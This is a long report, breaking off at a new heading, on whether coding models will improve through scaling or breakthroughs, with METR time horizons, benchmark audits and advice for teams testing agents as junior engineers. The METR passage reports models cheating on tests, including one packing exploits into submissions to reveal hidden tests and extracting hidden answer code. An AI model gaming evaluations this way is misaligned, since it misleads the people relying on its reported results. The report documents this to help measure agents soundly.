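# Whether AI coding models will improve through scaling or a breakthrough, and what that means for using them as junior engineers

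## What scaling, a breakthrough and "junior engineer" mean

A coding model is a large language model, a program that predicts text piece by piece, that its developer has trained further to write and change software. Programmers first used these models for autocomplete, then as chat assistants that answered requests for code, and then as coding agents. A coding agent runs a language model in a loop with tools, so that it can read, write, run and test code by itself. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, wrote in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that coding agents had spread widely within the previous year.

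Software teams now give agents work that once went to new engineers, so many people call the agents "junior engineers". Anyone who plans around them has to guess how good next year's models will be. People usually ask whether progress will come from scaling, meaning more of what already works, or will need a breakthrough. Both terms are imprecise, and so is the comparison with a junior engineer.

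### How developers make and run a coding model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in very large amounts of text and code. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that really came next more probable. Developers track the average error, or loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among three equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. With natural logarithms, that is a fall from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.5.

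OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques in use mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. The most important of these for coding is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Cursor trained its own model in these two stages. Its researchers started with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download, and continued its pretraining on a mixture of mostly code. In the reinforcement learning stage, the system picks a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times separately, scores the finished code for correctness, brevity and sound engineering, and updates the weights. To test how the stages connect, the researchers gave a smaller model three different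 amounts of extra pretraining and put each version through the same reinforcement learning run. Lower loss before the run predicted higher reward after it. Three versions of one small model are limited evidence, but the result fits Pachocki's view.

In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), each practice task consists of a written description, a software environment in which the code runs, and a verifier with two kinds of tests. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the change. Others already pass and must keep passing, which catches an agent that breaks one thing while fixing another. Training on such tasks takes a lot of computation, which *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, attributes to booting an isolated machine and running a test suite for every reward, after an episode of tens to hundreds of tool calls. The *Rufus-Air* run used only about 4,000 tasks,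 and its coding-agent stage changed the five reported scores by roughly −0.5 to +2.3 points.

Scoring also teaches a model unintended habits. During Cursor's training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and ignore its other tools. The researchers watch for habits like these and add extra rewards when needed.

Inference compute and the harness also affect how well a model works once it is in use. Inference compute is the computing power spent running the model, including on its reasoning before it answers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for coding. *45 Thoughts About Agents* contrasts the model, a gigantic file of numbers that takes a big project to update, with the agent software around it, which is ordinary code that engineers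 can improve a line at a time. A team's agent can therefore improve in a month when no new model comes out.

The layers do interact. Cursor trains its model inside the harness that customers use, so that training resembles real work. But some of what a model learns carries over to other tasks and harnesses. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks alone, and it improved on independent sets of tasks and under two harnesses not used in training.

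### Scaling, algorithmic progress and breakthroughs

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power or data with known methods. The increase can come at any of the stages above, through a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning tasks, or longer reasoning when the model is used. People who say scaling is over often mean only larger pretraining runs. The KAT-Coder report, for example, identifies training infrastructure, not model size, as the main obstacle to better coding agents, but automatically generating thousands more practice tasks is also scaling.

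Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that give the same ability for less computing power. Researchers measure it by fixing a level of performance and tracking how the computing power needed to reach it falls. The estimate depends heavily on how performance is measured. In the discussion under *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter objects that benchmark scores overstate the ability of later models, whose developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks, while estimates from pretraining alone understate it because they leave out gains from training after pretraining.

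In this report, a breakthrough is a new method that lifts progress clearly above its earlier trend. A clever improvement that only continues the trend does not count, because a steady supply of such improvements helped produce the trend. Under this definition, nobody can be sure a breakthrough has happened until some months of results have come in.

Reasoning models show how hard it is to separate scaling from a breakthrough. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, having learned through reinforcement learning which kinds of steps lead to answers that a computer can verify. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. In *2025*, a review of that year, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives "inference-scaling" as another name for the technique, which is fair because the method works by using more compute on each answer.

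Judged by trend, o1 looks like a breakthrough. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with a comment from November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2024) looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best models' rate of gain on the index roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived, and it was about constant before and after. Pretraining loss would not have shown this change. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's caveat that reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without changing its perplexity.

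But scaling up compute made the new recipe possible, and the recipe then gave developers a new way to use compute. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and it gained that ability through lower pretraining loss. OpenAI later followed o1 with o3 and o4-mini within months, and other laboratories adopted the recipe.

OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 also can't be clearly classed as scaling or a breakthrough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a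 similar default explanation, that two years of ordinary research came together just as the company put unused computing power to work. The distinction is still useful for forecasting, because budgets and chip orders can be used to project growth in spending but not the date of the next new recipe.

### What programmers noticed in late 2025

Nostalgebraist finds a similar doubling for Anthropic's models in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's, and suspects that Anthropic was late to adopt the same reasoning recipe. Many programmers changed their minds about coding agents around then.

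In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, dates the change to November 2025 and thinks the key event was Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model working inside the Claude Code harness. He also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that came out on 11 December; OpenAI's November releases belonged to the GPT-5.1 family. He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who after almost four decades of coding wrote his last lines by hand that autumn without realising they would be the last. Fowler also cites the Christmas break as a cause, because people who had been too busy to experiment had a couple of free weeks.

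Simon Willison's recollection helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 arrived, according to Willison (2026), *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, but he had not relied on it because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5 the first result was generally right. In Willison (2026), *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, he attributes this to OpenAI and Anthropic having spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable coding tasks, especially in combination with their own harnesses. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said more starkly that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", a remark Willison quotes in *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*.

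These are impressions, mostly from people who enjoy new tools, and none of them timed their work. Still, some came from declared sceptics, and a modest gain could feel sudden if it made using an agent faster than working by hand. Suppose a change takes an hour by hand, and briefing an agent and reviewing its work takes half an hour. When the agent fails, the programmer loses another half hour finding out why and then spends the hour anyway. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, using it takes 66 minutes on average. At 75%, it takes about 52 minutes.

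### Will models improve, why, and will users see it?

Arguments about the future of coding models often mix three questions: whether models will improve within months, what will cause the improvement, and whether deployed models, the ones customers can use today, will show it. A person can be confident about one of these and have no idea about another. In *AI tribalism* (2026), Nolan Lawson describes going in a year from thinking language models unfit for real software work to having Claude Code write about 90% of his code. He does not know whether to credit the new model, reinforcement learning or the design of the harness, and he does not need to know for his daily work. The cause matters for predictions beyond the next release or two, because a trend lasts only as long as its cause does.

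Events in 2026 showed that customers can't always use the models a lab has built. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, in June. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls, and customers did not get it back until 1 July. Teams that relied on the model lost access during those weeks, even though Anthropic's progress had not stopped.

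A more capable model is not always a better colleague. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a weekly review from December 2026, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but a step back on many forms of usefulness, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. The problem may be broader than one model. METR's time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete on benchmarks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real task that models handle reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of those horizons would predict. Some users also never use the best models. *Joy & Curiosity #105*, a programmer's newsletter, mentions a company that allows its staff $50 a week of credit on a cheaper model, where people doubt that agents change much.

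### Where the junior engineer comes in

People were comparing AI coders to junior engineers before any usable coding agent existed. *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, was open for almost four years before it closed in January 2026. Its standard was the full work cycle of someone just out of university: take a task from an email or an issue tracker, make the edits on a separate branch, write tests, submit the change for review, and go back and forth with managers about it.

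The question's creator resolved it NO, explaining that it was not yet useful to give Claude Code a junior's amount of work and simply review the result. Another participant objected that this was a new criterion. They argued that the published wording required an AI only to get through the loop about as well as the median new graduate, and that Opus 4.5 in a good harness already did. A third participant had spent more than $200 failing to get Claude to finish a project that he thought any junior worth hiring could do. The reply was that at least a fifth of real graduates would have failed it too. Much of this dispute is about how good junior engineers are.

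Working programmers use "junior engineer" more modestly, to describe a way of supervising agents. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, treats agents as skilled juniors, according to the notes in *Agent as Junior Engineer*. Agents usually manage a well-specified task, but they struggle to make a small change in a large codebase with many owners, or to judge which problems deserve attention. In *15+ years of working with coding agents*, an engineering lead compares reviewing an agent's output with mentoring new staff, whose work has value even when it takes several rounds. *Your Coding Agent Is a Junior Engineer Who Never Reads the Tests* (2026) recommends treating the agent as someone you do not entirely trust yet, by keeping the task narrow, handing over a failing test, and forbidding changes to the test file.

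Calling an agent a junior engineer in this sense means that it can do well-specified work, that it needs instructions, and that a person must review what it produces. It does not mean that the agent learns on the job or takes responsibility, as a human junior does. The comparison also becomes outdated quickly. By November 2026, Willison was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe, which is well beyond a graduate's reach, though he still had to provide the clear description.

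A team lead with six engineers in December 2026 could spend two months building a workflow around the current model, with scripts that split each ticket into pieces small enough for the agent, automatic retries, and a second agent to check the first. Or she could wait for the spring model. If that model handles whole tickets, she won't need most of the scripts. If it doesn't, waiting will have lost her months of useful output. *It's already happened* argues against waiting, on the grounds that programming would still be changing even if all work on language models had stopped with the models of late 2025.

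O'Shei (2026), in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, offers her a way to judge new releases. A release is a real turning point if it makes a capability dependable enough that a team can remove defensive scaffolding. A team that treats every better benchmark score as a turning point will rewrite its tools every few weeks. The same distinction helps her sort the two months of work before she starts. A good test suite will be as useful with the spring model as with this one, but she should expect to delete the script that splits tickets, which exists only because the current agent gets lost in large ones.

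## Measure what coding models can do now

A team lead who wonders whether the spring model will handle whole tickets first needs to know how large a ticket today's models can handle. The figure people cite most often is METR's 50% time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that METR expects a model to have a 50% chance of completing. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent runs for 12 hours.

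### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

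An agent then attempts each task six times. METR searches the runs for cheating, rescores the ones that need it, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(b × log2(task length / horizon)))

The formula uses the 50% horizon. For a task of exactly that length, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by exp(−b), so a larger b means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

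Those two published points are enough to calculate b. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces it, gives about 12.0 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. At 80% the model succeeds four times for each failure, so exp(b × log2(70/720)) must equal 1/4, which makes b about 0.41. For a two-hour task, the formula then gives a success rate of about 74%.

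So a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about a quarter of two-hour tasks and, by the same curve, about one in eleven fifteen-minute tasks. The last column below shows the same two-hour calculation for the other models Metavert lists.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied chance on a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 67% |
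| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 69% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 85% |

The headline horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the chance of finishing a two-hour task rose by only about seven percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has roughly half of Opus 4.6's headline horizon but is about as likely to finish a two-hour task. I wouldn't read much into the order of the models, since the intervals around the 80% figures overlap heavily. But for a team whose tickets mostly take an hour or two, I'd look at the 80% column first. The table is also out of date. Metavert notes that by October METR's page had no estimate for any newer frontier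 model.

A 74% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure therefore helps with some tickets and wastes money on others.

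### Two hours for whom?

METR warns that the people it times have little context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, because they have never seen the project before. An engineer who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long professionals would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs.

This is close to a junior engineer's first week, except that METR's contractors are experienced programmers who are new only to the project, so a new graduate would probably need longer. To compare her tickets with METR's figures, a team lead needs to estimate how long a competent contractor would take on the first day, not how long she would take herself. A fix that takes her twenty minutes because she remembers why the module was written that way could easily be a two-hour task on METR's scale.

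METR's tasks are also less messy than office work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole.

### Where the measurement breaks down

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which a forecaster wrote after Opus 4.6 far exceeded expectations, cites the small number of long tasks and the estimated lengths as reasons not to take the model's 12-hour estimate literally. METR's 95% interval for the model runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours and lowered the figure after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting.

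The choice of tasks matters too. When METR switched from its older suite to the current one and adopted new software for running the tests, the measured horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are that long.

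Cheating makes measurements on long tasks even less reliable. According to Metavert, a METR report from May 2026 found that on tasks longer than eight hours, human reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes as illegitimate. A month later, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model packed exploits into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR endorses none of its three estimates of the model's time horizon, which Metavert gives as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

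METR has since extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

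Agents can already do very long jobs when the goal is exact. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers think an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, the best result at the time, but no model rebuilt any of the largest programs. The originals are public, so models may have seen some of the code in training. More importantly, few tickets come with a finished program to imitate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly argues that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

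### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a real problem report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests decide whether its solution works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would accept solutions that pass. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

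The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after that correction, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the test score.

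This is good evidence that passing tests is easier than passing review, but weaker evidence about current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company had also found design faults in SWE-bench Verified, as well as contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that scores no longer gave a meaningful signal of ability and recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks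 were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete solutions, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure acceptance directly. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe, and wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that misses any blocker scores zero. A solution that clears them all earns a weighted share of the points. Some of the checks are unusual:

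- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- The change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it adds.
- A language model compares the code with written standards of style and design.

In one task, the agent has to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. This didn't change the output, but the maintainer counted it as a blocker because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where the helper prints. Many reviewers would have asked for the fix in a comment and approved the change, so a score of zero here doesn't always mean the code is useless.

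Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) brought larger changes and more blockers in October. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place fixes the same bug in nearby code. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, Grok 4.7 at 28.6% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 17.7%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The most expensive model isn't always necessary. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Sol within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

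Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% means that at least 49% of its attempts cleared all the blockers. The true share is probably higher, because solutions that clear the blockers usually lose some points on style, so maintainers would not necessarily reject the other half. Scores also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. On the original FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are useful for ranking models, but much less useful for predicting how many of a team's tickets an agent will get right.

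Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### How a team can run its own test

Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark that the data company made from 65 changes its engineers had already merged. For each change, the agent gets a written description of the task and the codebase as it was before the engineers' work. The agent passes if its code passes the tests that shipped with the real change. Because almost all of the code is private, models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

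A smaller team could do the same with about 30 tickets, as a compromise between effort and noise. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate will usually fall between 54% and 86% on 30 tickets, and between 61% and 79% on 100. Thirty tickets are enough to tell an agent that fails half the time from one that rarely fails, but not to reliably tell a 60% success rate from 75%, which was the difference between losing and saving time in the earlier example of the one-hour change. A team comparing two models should at least give both the same tickets, so that an unusually easy or hard selection affects them equally.

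Picking tickets by a rule, such as every fifth one merged in the last six months, avoids the bias of choosing from memory, which favors the interesting ones. Many will be unsuitable. Snowflake started one search with 13,965 changes from a single month, and simple rules cut them to 4,218. A language model then ranked those, AI agents inspected 384 of the top candidates, and 84 passed. Common reasons to drop a change are that it only makes the same mechanical edit in many files, or that its tests require exact wording. The remaining tickets should resemble the team's real mix of sizes and areas. At Snowflake, agents passed 80% of attempts on changes in Java alone and 55% on changes that crossed Java and C++, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. Teams need to run the tickets to learn which are hard, because a language model's predicted pass rates barely matched the real ones.

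Before the first run, the team should check that the real fix passes each ticket's tests and that an empty change fails them. It should also remove the later version history, or the agent may look up the answer. The team should then run each ticket three times. Snowflake's best agent solved 62 of its 65 tasks at least once in three tries, but that overstates how often an agent will succeed for users who review only one attempt. The share of all attempts that pass is closer to what they will experience.

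Carefully rewriting the tickets makes the agent look better than it will in everyday use, when somebody pastes in two vague sentences. But if a ticket stays vague, hidden tests may fail a good solution for choosing a different function name. Snowflake avoids this by checking that each description names any new class or method its hidden tests depend on. A team could do the same for most of its tickets, leave perhaps ten in their original wording, and have a person judge the agent's work on those. Those ten matter because working out what a ticket means is a large part of what a junior engineer has to learn.

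To score the agent, a reviewer who did not work on the original change should assess one randomly chosen passing attempt per ticket. The reviewer decides whether to merge it, merge it after small changes, or reject it, and notes the reason and the minutes spent. The team should mix in a few of the original human changes without labels, as METR did. If the reviewer accepts only two thirds of those, the agent's acceptance rate should be compared with two thirds rather than 100%. After a rejection, the agent should get the comments and one chance to revise before a second review, since that is how the team would work in practice. Someone should also read the full logs of a few passing runs to check that the agent solved the problem and didn't just find a way around the tests.

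The team should keep the tickets and record the model, harness and reasoning setting for every run. When a new model comes out, the team should try it in the old harness before updating anything else. Otherwise, the team won't know whether a better score came from the model or the harness.

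## Project the recent trend forward

A team that has tested an agent on its own tickets knows how good the agent is now. To guess what the spring model will do, it also needs a rate of improvement. METR gets one by plotting the time horizons of successive record-setting models against their release dates. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The points fall close to a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Projecting it forward takes one step:

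future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. METR compared it with linear growth and with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date. Exponential growth fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed yet and nothing in the data shows where it would. That is sensible, but it means the line can't predict a slowdown.

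### The choice of window

The doubling time depends on where the line starts. When METR moved to its current task suite in January 2026, it published these figures, with 95% intervals where it had them:

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, current tasks | Growth per year, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
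| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the trend line from 2019 on the current tasks still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The figures have changed a little since then. According to Metavert, METR's fit as of October put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. After METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

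A six-month projection depends moderately on which window the forecaster uses to measure the trend. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.9 at the rate since 2019 and 4.2 at the rate since 2024. Over two years those factors become 13 and about 300, so a long projection depends mostly on the choice of window.

A trend fitted to a short period captures a recent change of pace, but it rests on few models. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024. A few months and releases later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024, on the same older tasks, was 109 days, faster than either. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's switch to its current suite raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend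 since 2023 about a fifth steeper.

### Which curve predicts best

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) approaches the problem differently, by asking which curve would have made the best forecasts. Epoch's researchers took four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has to write machine-learning code for unusual data

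They fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fit the data. The other five curved upward, some gently and some, like the hyperbola, towards infinity.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers scored each curve on data it had not been fitted to. For the Capabilities Index, they fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. They then added the next model and repeated this until the data ran out. They measured errors at several forecast lengths and chose six months as the main one before they started, because a shorter period is hardly a forecast and a longer one leaves too little data to check against. They also repeated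 the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

On the first three measures, progress had sped up compared with a single line from 2023. The two-line curve predicted best across them, with reasoning models bringing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several upward-bending curves predicted about as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate. The two-line curve would mean that the acceleration has already happened and progress is now steady at a faster pace, while an upward-bending curve would mean that the pace is still rising. The two give similar forecasts for next spring but very different ones for 2029.

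The winning curve also needs someone to label the models as reasoning or non-reasoning, so although it describes the last change of pace well, it cannot predict the next one.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting the data best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that laboratories have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. The test for a change in trend could also easily have missed one, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

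The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Programs can check the results of many tasks in both fields, and reinforcement learning depends on such checks. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. But a program also scores WeirdML. If Epoch's explanation is right, a task benefits from the faster trend only if it has a checkable answer and resembles the conditions in which laboratories train, where an agent can run its code, read the error and try again many times.

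That probably divides a software team's backlog in two. A bug that the agent can reproduce on its own machine, with tests that run in a minute, closely resembles a training task, but a fault that appears only on a customer's hardware, or a change that takes a week of live traffic to judge, does not, even if the code is simple. METR's November results suggest that models are also weaker at work no program can grade. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations badly and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

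### Six months ahead from a 12-hour horizon

Suppose the team's current model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Claude Opus 4.6, so that the success formula and the slope of 0.41 calculated earlier apply. That is well below today's best, since Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The table shows the result six months later under four assumptions. METR rounds its 196 days to seven months, and 131 days is about 4.3 months.

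| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Chance on a two-hour task | Chance on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 7 months (since 2019) | 22 hours | 80% | 64% |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 32 hours | 84% | 69% |
| 2.9 months (since 2024) | 50 hours | 87% | 75% |

At the 4.3-month doubling rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.6, but the agent would still fail 31 out of a hundred eight-hour tasks, down from 44. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5, so odds of 1.27 to 1 become 2.2 to 1. This is a real improvement, but the agent would still fail too often for a team to stop reviewing its work.

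The same projection is more favorable for a team that sets a minimum success rate and looks for the largest tasks that meet it. If the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon grows by the same factor as the 50% horizon. It would go from 70 minutes to about two hours at the slow rate, or three hours at the faster one. Many tickets take one to three hours, so the lead might be able to hand over many more of them with reasonable confidence.

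The slope is uncertain. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. That implies a slope of roughly 0.67. With this steeper curve, six months at the 4.3-month rate would raise the chance of success on an eight-hour task from about 53% to 74%, a gain of 21 points instead of 13. METR's other plausible curves mostly shift the two horizons in the same directions, so the gains in the table may be somewhat too small.

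A team that has run the test on its own tickets can replace METR's starting point with its own pass rate. Suppose the agent passes 60% of them, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With a slope of 0.41, six months of progress multiplies the odds by about 1.4 at the slow rate and 1.8 at the faster one, giving a pass rate of 68% or 73%. In the earlier example of a one-hour change, an agent saved time if it succeeded more than two thirds of the time, so either rate would take this team just past that point. The calculation assumes that the team's tickets get easier for agents at the same pace as METR's tasks, which is doubtful for the messier ones.

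Some forecasters would use a faster rate than any in the table. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common argument that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on his article replied that a junior developer who becomes good at delivering a major feature over several weeks, with little supervision, does not automatically become as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project. The objection seems right about people, whose later skills take years of experience to develop. Models may not meet the same obstacle, but so far neither side has results on tasks lasting several months.

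### When the tests run out of hard tasks

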